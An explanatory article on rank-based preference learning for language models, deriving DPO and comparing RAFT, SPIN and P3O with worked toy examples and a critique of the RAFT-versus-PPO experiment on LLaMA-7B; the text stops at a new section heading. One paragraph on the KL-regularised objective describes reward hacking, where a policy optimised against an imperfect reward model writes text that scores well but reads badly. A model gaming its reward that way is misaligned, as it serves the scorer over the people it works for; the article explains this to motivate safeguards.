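# Rank-based preference learning for language models: RAFT, SPIN, P3O and their comparison with DPO

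## What does it mean to train a language model on ranked responses?

Preference learning methods adjust a language model after its initial training, using judgements about which of several responses to the same prompt is better. These judgements can come from people, another language model or a scoring program. Developers use these methods to make a model follow instructions and to steer it away from false or abusive text. Comparisons are useful because labellers often find it hard to score a response directly, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues note in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023).

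The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns the comparisons into a numerical reward and then trains the language model to produce responses that receive a higher reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

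But RLHF is cumbersome, and in 2023 and early 2024 researchers proposed several simpler ways to use the same kind of information. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) samples several responses and trains the model on the one with the highest reward. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats responses from an existing dataset as better than the model's own. Pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O) samples two responses and scales each update by the difference between their rewards. (RAFT and P3O are also the names of unrelated methods.) All four methods rest on a handful of formulas.

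### The probability of a response

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The model is then a probability distribution over responses. The preference-learning literature calls this distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

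A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 has probability 0.2. At realistic lengths, the probability becomes very small even when every token is likely. A response of 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Training methods therefore use the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum.

The simplest way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

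$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, in this case over prompts and the example responses that go with them. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches the distribution of the examples. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT dataset came to about 13,000 training prompts.

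SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which limits what it can learn. Raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of others, since probabilities sum to 1, but the loss doesn't distinguish a response that is slightly worse than the demonstration from one that is disastrous. Rankings provide this information by showing which responses are better than others.

One toy example can illustrate RAFT, SPIN, P3O and DPO. Suppose a model can answer some prompt in only three ways, A, B and C. After SFT, it gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response is the worst one. The model's average reward is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$. Training should not move the model too far from a frozen copy of itself, called the *reference model* and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

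### From rankings to a reward model

The basic unit of data is the *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other as rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). Longer rankings can be split into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. Since $K$ responses yield $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single training element prevented this and also saved computation.

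Labellers do not always agree. In the InstructGPT project the training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a sensible account of preference has to be probabilistic. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

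The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, called the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. In the toy case a labeller prefers C to B with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and C to A with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Readers who go to the P3O paper should know that the last form of this formula there has a sign slip. Wu and colleagues print the denominator as $1 + \exp(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, which would make the better response the less likely winner; the exponent should be $r(y_2) - r(y_1)$. (The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea from pairs to rankings of any length.)

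A *reward model* is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. To train one, developers take the model after SFT, replace its final layer and fit it to the pairs by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves, so there may not have been much room above it.

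The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. Bradley–Terry also assumes that preferences reflect a single scale of quality. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Raheja and Pochhi point out that real preferences break this assumption, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different annotators want different things.

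### The KL-regularised objective

Once we have a reward model, we can train the language model to maximise the average reward of its responses. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, which puts probability 1 on the response with the highest reward and 0 on everything else. In the toy case, the model would answer C every time. For a real model this is risky because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, and a policy optimised hard enough against it produces text that scores well but reads badly, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

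The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The *KL divergence* measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over responses from the new policy. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes it.

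With $\beta = 1$ in the toy case, the reference model scores 0.7, since it has no divergence penalty. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but has a divergence of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$, so it scores 0.39. The policy with the highest possible reward therefore scores worse than leaving the reference model unchanged. The direction of the divergence also matters, as Dong and colleagues explain, because this form discourages the new policy from giving much probability to responses to which the initial model gave little, and it rules out responses that the initial model could never have produced.

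### Policy gradient and PPO

How does one maximise such an objective? SFT has target responses to imitate, whereas a reward arrives only after the model has produced some text, and one cannot differentiate through the act of sampling. The *policy gradient* gets around this. For a plain average reward,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

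where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. In practice one samples a response, scores it, and pushes its log-probability up in proportion to the score. The estimate is noisy. If the three toy rewards were 100, 101 and 102, every sampled response would receive an enormous push upwards, and only the slight excess of C's push over the others would carry any information. The cure is to subtract a baseline $b$ and use $r(y) - b$, the *advantage*. The average gradient stays the same, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the policy's own responses is zero: it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. With the toy model's average reward of 0.7 as the baseline, the advantages are −0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.3 for C, and A now goes down when the model samples it.

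Generating text is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. But the batch came from an older version of the policy, and after a few steps it no longer represents the current one. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits how far a batch can move the policy. In language generation each token counts as one action. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability under the old policy, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be the estimated advantage. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) states the objective in full, which in this notation reads

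$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

Clipping keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had an old probability of 0.20, the objective stops growing once training raises that probability to 0.24, and the gradient no longer increases it. If other updates have instead lowered the probability to 0.10, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient still raises the probability. Because the objective always takes the smaller term, Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

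PPO needs an advantage for each token, but the reward model scores only complete responses. PPO therefore credits the reward to the last token, adds a KL penalty at every token, and trains another network, the *critic* or value function, to predict the future reward from a partial response. Generalised advantage estimation uses these predictions to spread the credit over the tokens. As Dong and colleagues point out, a typical PPO run therefore holds four models in memory at once: the policy in training, the reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and the critic. All four can be large language models. Wu and colleagues list details that can make PPO unstable, including how one normalises, scales and clips the reward and how one initialises the critic. In InstructGPT, the critic started as a copy of the reward model.

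### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the fact that the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, which one can write down without running any reinforcement learning. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, takes a few lines of algebra. Fix a prompt $x$. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right] = \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

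The denominator on the right looks almost like a probability distribution. It is never negative, but it does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$, the *normaliser*, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. To get $\pi^*$, we multiply the reference model's probability of each response by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescale the results to sum to one.

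With $\beta = 1$ the toy case looks like this, the normaliser being $0.500 + 0.815 + 1.478 = 2.793$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimum | Log of optimum over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The optimal policy gives C a little over half of the probability and A about a sixth. Its average reward is 1.35, its divergence from the reference is 0.32, and the objective is 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the reference model and 0.39 for a policy that always answers C. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. At $\beta = 10$, the optimal probabilities are 0.465 for A, 0.308 for B and 0.227 for C. At $\beta = 0.1$, C gets almost all the probability.

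For a real language model the formula is useless as it stands. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and their number grows exponentially with length. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and moving the normaliser to the side of the reward gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Any reward function thus has an equivalent description in terms of its optimal policy. The right-hand side is the *implicit reward*, which the last column of the table lists for the toy case. The values −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973 are the original rewards 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by $\log Z = 1.027$, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

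And gaps are all that Bradley–Terry requires. The normaliser depends on the prompt and not on the response, so in the difference $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel, and the intractable sum disappears. What remains is a preference probability made up entirely of quantities that one can compute. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, ask that it make the observed choices as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

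$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$ is the implicit reward of the current policy. The formula is the reward model's loss with this implicit reward substituted for the reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Training needs only the policy and the reference model, with no sampling or critic. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference model in the formula still imposes the KL constraint implicitly.

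The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight moves closer to 1 for pairs the policy ranks wrongly and is close to 0 for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

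### What the loss leaves free

The two responses enter the DPO loss only through a difference, the *margin* between their implicit rewards. Nothing in the formula refers to the level of either. Suppose that the data contain a single pair, with C chosen and B rejected, and that $\beta$ is again 1. Consider two policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin of C over B | DPO loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
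| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.70 |
| Policy 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.609 | 0.182 | 1.15 |
| Policy 2 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.609 | 0.182 | 0.23 |

Policy 1 is the desired result. Policy 2 halves the probability of the *chosen* response and cuts that of the rejected response to a tenth. The lost probability goes to A, the worst of the three responses, which does not appear in the data. Both policies still have the same DPO loss, because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, which is the same for both.

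The loss permits this outcome, but training doesn't necessarily produce it. If the model were a table with one free parameter per response, a DPO gradient step on this pair would always make the chosen response more likely. In a neural network, the same parameters affect every response, so a step that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely, for example when the two share most of their words. Raheja and Pochhi call this effect *likelihood displacement* and list it among the known failure modes of preference learning. How often it happens and whether it does harm have to be tested in experiments that compare DPO with its rivals.

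More data would help, up to a point. Suppose labellers compare A with B and B with C many times, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the better response wins 73% of the time. The average loss for each pair is then lowest at a margin of 1, the true difference in reward. Only one policy has this margin for both pairs and probabilities that sum to 1, and it is the optimum of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

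Real datasets rarely contain the same pair twice. A pair with only one label looks like a preference of 100%, and no finite margin is large enough to fit that. The loss keeps falling as the policy widens the margin between the two responses, and the reference model does not prevent this. Raheja and Pochhi argue more generally that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during the training that leads to it. They think this is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO, which applies its penalty at every step.

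### Offline, online and iterative training

In its original form, DPO is an *offline* method that trains on a fixed dataset of response pairs, which another model may have written. *Online* methods such as PPO sample responses from the current policy throughout training and obtain a judgement on each. *Iterative* training works in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of responses, a reward model or a labeller ranks them, and the policy trains on the result. The improved policy then generates the next batch.

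These terms describe where the data come from, and one can combine them freely with different losses. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) insist on this separation in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. DPO, like any other method, can run online if an evaluator can compare fresh responses. *Online DPO* does this, and *iterative DPO*, as Raheja and Pochhi describe it, alternates between generating new preference data with the current policy and running DPO on them.

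The literature classifies these methods in different ways. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, use only two categories, and class RAFT, P3O and iterative DPO as online and standard DPO as offline. Under the threefold division, RAFT is iterative because it collects a batch, trains on it and then collects another. SPIN is also iterative, but the model writes only new rejected responses in each round, while the chosen ones always come from the same dataset.

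The toy case shows why the source of the data should matter. If an offline dataset compares A with B many times but never includes C, the DPO loss can fix only the ratio of B's probability to A's, at about 1.63. The true optimum has this ratio, but so does a policy that answers A 38% of the time, B 62% of the time and C never. A method that samples from the policy itself would have encountered C in one draw out of five. Raheja and Pochhi report a general theorem by Song and colleagues: offline methods like DPO are guaranteed to reach the optimum only if their data cover everything that any policy might write, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the optimal policy would write. Full coverage is trivial with three responses but infeasible for all English paragraphs, so the practical question is how much incomplete coverage hurts the trained policy.

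### Ranking as selection, as label and as weight

RAFT, SPIN and P3O all rank responses to the same prompt, yet they put the ranking to different uses. Gao and colleagues offer a convenient way to see this. Leaving aside an average over tokens, the training direction of nearly every method in the field has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where the coefficient $\delta$ says how hard to push a response, and in which direction. SFT sets $\delta$ to 1 for every example. The policy gradient sets it to the advantage. In DPO it is positive for the chosen response and negative for the rejected one, with a size that shrinks as the margin grows.

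RAFT uses the ranking to select training data. If the model samples A, B and C once each and the reward model ranks C highest, C gets a coefficient of 1 and A and B get 0. The model is then trained on C with ordinary SFT. Nothing pushes A and B down except that probabilities must sum to 1. Only the order of the rewards matters, so the training data would be the same if C had scored 200 instead of 2. Dong and colleagues regard this as a strength because it makes RAFT less sensitive to the scale of the reward model.

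SPIN assumes the ranking rather than getting it from a reward model or a labeller. Chen and colleagues take a prompt from an SFT dataset, let the model answer it, mark the dataset's response as chosen and the model's as rejected, and train with a logistic loss much like DPO's. The label is correct when the dataset's response is better than the model's, which is plausible early in training and less so later. If the dataset's response to the toy prompt is B, SPIN gets a correct pair each time the model answers A. But when the model answers C, SPIN trains it to prefer B, which has reward 1, to C, which has reward 2.

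P3O weights each update by the difference in reward between two responses drawn from the policy. The gradient that Wu and colleagues derive contains the factor $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$. The sign of this factor depends only on the ranking and determines which response becomes more likely and which becomes less likely. Its size determines how far they move. A draw of C and A has a weight of 2, while a draw of C and B has a weight of 1. Adding a constant to all three rewards changes nothing, which is appropriate because the reward model determines only differences between rewards. But if C scored 200 instead of 2, the weight for C against B would rise from 1 to 199, even though the order of the responses would be the same. P3O is therefore not strictly an ordinal method, since it relies on the reward model to get the distances between responses right as well as their order.

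## How does RAFT learn from the best of several responses?

RAFT builds on *best-of-K sampling*, which draws $K$ responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the best. This improves the output without any training, but every answer requires $K$ generations. Dong and colleagues instead train the model on the best responses, so that it learns to write similar ones in a single attempt. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

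### One round of RAFT

In each round, the model answers each prompt in a batch $K$ times. The reward model scores the responses, and RAFT keeps the best one for each prompt. The model then trains on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss. Dong and colleagues use batches of 2,048 prompts and train on the kept responses twice. With $K = 32$, a round generates 65,536 responses and discards 63,488 of them. The rounds continue until the average reward stops rising.

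The ranking compares only responses to the same prompt. In a variant that uses less compute, the model answers each prompt once and trains on the top fraction $1/K$ of the whole batch. This requires rewards to be comparable across prompts, which a reward model trained on comparisons within a prompt does not guarantee, because its zero point can differ from one prompt to the next.

The *temperature* $\lambda$ controls how varied the $K$ responses are. Sampling at temperature $\lambda$ raises the probability of each possible next token to the power $1/\lambda$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If we treat the toy model's three answers as single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, so C appears about half as often. A higher temperature helps best-of-K because there is little to choose from when the responses are nearly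 identical. If the temperature is too high, however, the model may write random symbols. Dong and colleagues recommend looking at the initial model's winning responses before choosing a value.

RAFT does not need a KL penalty, but it can include one by ranking the responses on an adjusted reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

A response then loses points if the current model favours it more than the reference model did.

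Sampling, scoring and training do not have to happen at the same time. One can load the language model, save its responses, unload it, load the reward model, save the scores, and then reload the language model for training. Any machine that can run SFT on the model can therefore also run RAFT, whereas PPO usually keeps four models in memory. The KL adjustment also requires probabilities from the reference model, but one can load that model separately too.

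This separation also lets one model learn from another's best responses. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo-2.7B. Its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.210 when it trained on its own best responses, and to 0.739 when it trained on those of the larger LLaMA-7B.

### What exact fitting would do

We can work out what repeated rounds of RAFT do to the model if we assume that each round of SFT exactly reproduces the distribution of the winners, no two responses have the same reward, the temperature is 1, and there is no KL penalty.

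Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single sample is no better than $y$. In the toy case $F$ is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. The best of $K$ samples is no better than $y$ only if all $K$ samples are no better than $y$, which has probability $F(y)^K$. To get the probability that $y$ itself wins, we subtract the probability that all $K$ samples are strictly worse:

$$\pi_K(y) = F(y)^K - F^-(y)^K$$

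where $F^-(y)$ is the probability that one sample is strictly worse than $y$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this formula for any model with finitely many responses and no ties. With $K = 2$, the toy values of $F$ become 0.25, 0.64 and 1, so the new probabilities are 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36.

The next round starts from these probabilities and raises $F$ to the power $K$ again. After $t$ rounds the exponent is $K^t$, so $t$ rounds of best-of-$K$ are equivalent to one round of best-of-$K^t$ from the original model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use the same identity for a related method that trains a model to imitate best-of-K. The toy model develops as follows, with the divergence measured from the reference model:

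| Rounds with K = 2 | Equivalent | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One sample | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | Best of 2 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.360 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Best of 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Best of 8 | 0.004 | 0.164 | 0.832 | 1.83 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| No limit | Always the best | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

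B gains at first because it usually beats A, and it loses later, once C is common. The last column is the KL-regularised objective with $\beta = 1$, whose maximum is 1.03. RAFT gets close to this maximum in the first two rounds and then moves away from it, towards a policy that always answers C.

The choice of $K$ and the number of rounds therefore partly control how far the model moves from the reference model, as $\beta$ does in RLHF. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-K is the exact solution of a KL-regularised problem with $\beta = 1/(K-1)$, in which the reward is $\log F(y)$ plus a small correction. This reward depends only on how a response ranks among the reference model's samples. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, avoiding very bad responses matters more than finding excellent ones.

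Under the formula above, the distribution of best-of-K winners does not approach the ordinary KL-regularised optimum as the number of samples goes to infinity. With unlimited samples C wins every time, whereas the optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives it a probability of only 0.529. Some accounts nevertheless equate best-of-K with that optimum, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) states that the winners approach it in this limit.

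The adjusted reward pulls the policy back, but crudely. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, it leaves the ranking unchanged for two rounds. Before the third round, the adjusted rewards are 2.08 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.92 for C, so A now wins whenever the model samples it. At the optimum, all three adjusted rewards would be equal. But RAFT picks the top-ranked response however small its lead, so near the optimum the policy can oscillate instead of converging.

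### The gain and the cost of a larger K

How much can best-of-K raise the reward? If all rewards lie within a range of width $B$, Dong and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le K} r(x,y_i)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{2}}$$

This is a ceiling, and the actual gain may be much smaller. In the toy model, $B = 2$, so the ceiling for $K = 2$ is 1.18, while the gain is 0.41. The ceiling grows very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of $K$. Quadrupling the samples from 8 to 32 raises it by only 29%. This is why RAFT repeats the process many times with a moderate $K$ instead of running it once with a huge $K$.

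There is a similar formula for the distance from the original model. Suppose that the model has so many possible responses that we can treat a response's rank $u$ as a continuous number between 0 and 1. Under the original model every rank is equally likely, and under best-of-K the density is $K u^{K-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/K$ among the winners,

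$$\mathrm{KL} = \log K + (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-K, although many papers had reported it as the exact value. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely responses, so the divergence can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, even though the expression grows without limit as $K$ increases. In the toy case with $K = 2$, the bound is 0.19 and the true value is 0.14. The bound is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the model is unlikely to produce it twice, which is usually true of long text. For $K = 32$, the bound is about 2.5.

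Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-K beats a fresh sample from the original model at most $K/(K+1)$ of the time, because each of the $K+1$ samples is equally likely to be the best, and the fresh one is the best with probability $1/(K+1)$. For $K = 32$ the win rate can reach 97%. But this win rate is measured with the same reward model that picked the winner, and people may disagree with it.

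With exact fitting, the divergence after $t$ rounds would be up to roughly $t \log K - 1$, while the upper bound on the reward gain would grow only with the square root of $t$. Each further round would therefore raise that bound by less while adding about the same divergence.

### The experiment on LLaMA-7B

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, Meta's language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 112,000 chosen responses and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the pairs. The reward model correctly predicted about 75% of the labels in a validation set. They then ran RAFT and PPO from the same fine-tuned model and measured the average reward on 4,608 held-out prompts.

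They also measured *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts a given text, on about 6,000 of the dataset's chosen responses. A large increase suggests that training has damaged the model's general command of language.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 | 119.9 |
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
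| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

RAFT with $K = 32$ achieved an average reward of 2.294, compared with 2.077 for PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Both exceeded the 1.873 average for the dataset's chosen responses. RAFT also had lower perplexity than PPO.

In practice, RAFT falls far short of what exact fitting would produce. Best-of-32 sampling from the initial model had an average reward of 3.43, which a perfectly fitted model would match after one round. RAFT with $K = 32$ typically took 10 to 12 rounds to converge and ended more than one point lower, though the comparison is rough because the two averages may come from different prompts. By the $K^t$ formula, ten exact rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of about $10^{15}$ responses. Real training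 has a much weaker effect, probably because the model sees one winner for each of 2,048 prompts and has to generalise from these to all other prompts. The formula therefore describes how RAFT tends to change a model but greatly overstates the size of the change.

Increasing $K$ raised the reward modestly. At temperature 0.85, the final reward was 2.180 for $K = 8$, 2.251 for $K = 16$ and 2.329 for $K = 32$, with the same perplexity each time. Temperature affected the reward even less. With $K = 8$, the reward was 2.198 at temperature 0.7, 2.180 at 0.85 and 2.143 at 1.0. The highest temperature produced the most varied text, and using a larger $K$ at that temperature more than made up for the lost reward.

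The KL adjustment also had little effect. With $K = 8$, raising its coefficient from 0 to 0.1 lowered the reward from 2.143 to 2.029 and kept the model closer to its starting point, while perplexity stayed between 3.92 and 3.95. With PPO, the weaker KL penalty led to visibly worse perplexity.

GPT-4 and seven human evaluators compared the models' responses to 100 random test prompts. The humans did not know which model wrote each response. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed.

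| RAFT with K = 32 against | GPT-4: win / lose / tie | Humans: win / lose / tie |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 65 / 32 / 3 | 66 / 14 / 20 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 69 / 28 / 3 | 44 / 32 / 24 |
| RAFT with K = 8 | 48 / 37 / 15 | 40 / 24 / 36 |

Human raters showed a clear preference between RAFT and the more strongly penalised PPO model. Their 44 to 32 split between RAFT and the other PPO model is not clear evidence of a preference, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if people had no real preference.

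RAFT was also faster than PPO. It took 5 hours with $K = 8$, about 6 with $K = 16$ and about 7 with $K = 32$, while the fastest PPO run took about 8.7 hours. A larger $K$ meant more sampling but fewer rounds.

### How fair was the comparison with PPO?

RAFT updated all of the model's parameters. PPO ran out of memory on the eight available GPUs, so Dong and colleagues trained it with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Any difference between the results could therefore come from the algorithm or from the number of trainable parameters. The experiment supports only the claim that RAFT performed better on this hardware than the version of PPO that would fit. That may be enough for a developer with the same GPUs, but it does not establish that selecting the best responses is better than PPO's policy gradient.

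The KL coefficient matters too. PPO with the weaker penalty reached a reward of 2.16, slightly above RAFT with $K = 8$. RAFT therefore needs a larger $K$ to lead in reward, and its lead over this PPO model is about 0.13 rather than 0.22. Its lead in perplexity is more robust, since both PPO models did worse than both RAFT models in the table. The researchers tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates for PPO and left its sampling settings at their software's defaults.

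Another problem is that Dong and colleagues used the same reward model for training and evaluation. They also included held-out data in the reward model's training, which they thought would make the test more reliable. The reward column therefore measures how well each method optimises this reward model. The human and GPT-4 verdicts are more independent, but they rest on only 100 prompts, and RAFT's responses were about a fifth longer than PPO's. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length, but it may not have done so.

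No DPO baseline was part of the experiment, so its numbers say nothing about whether RAFT or DPO works better.

### ReST and the Llama models

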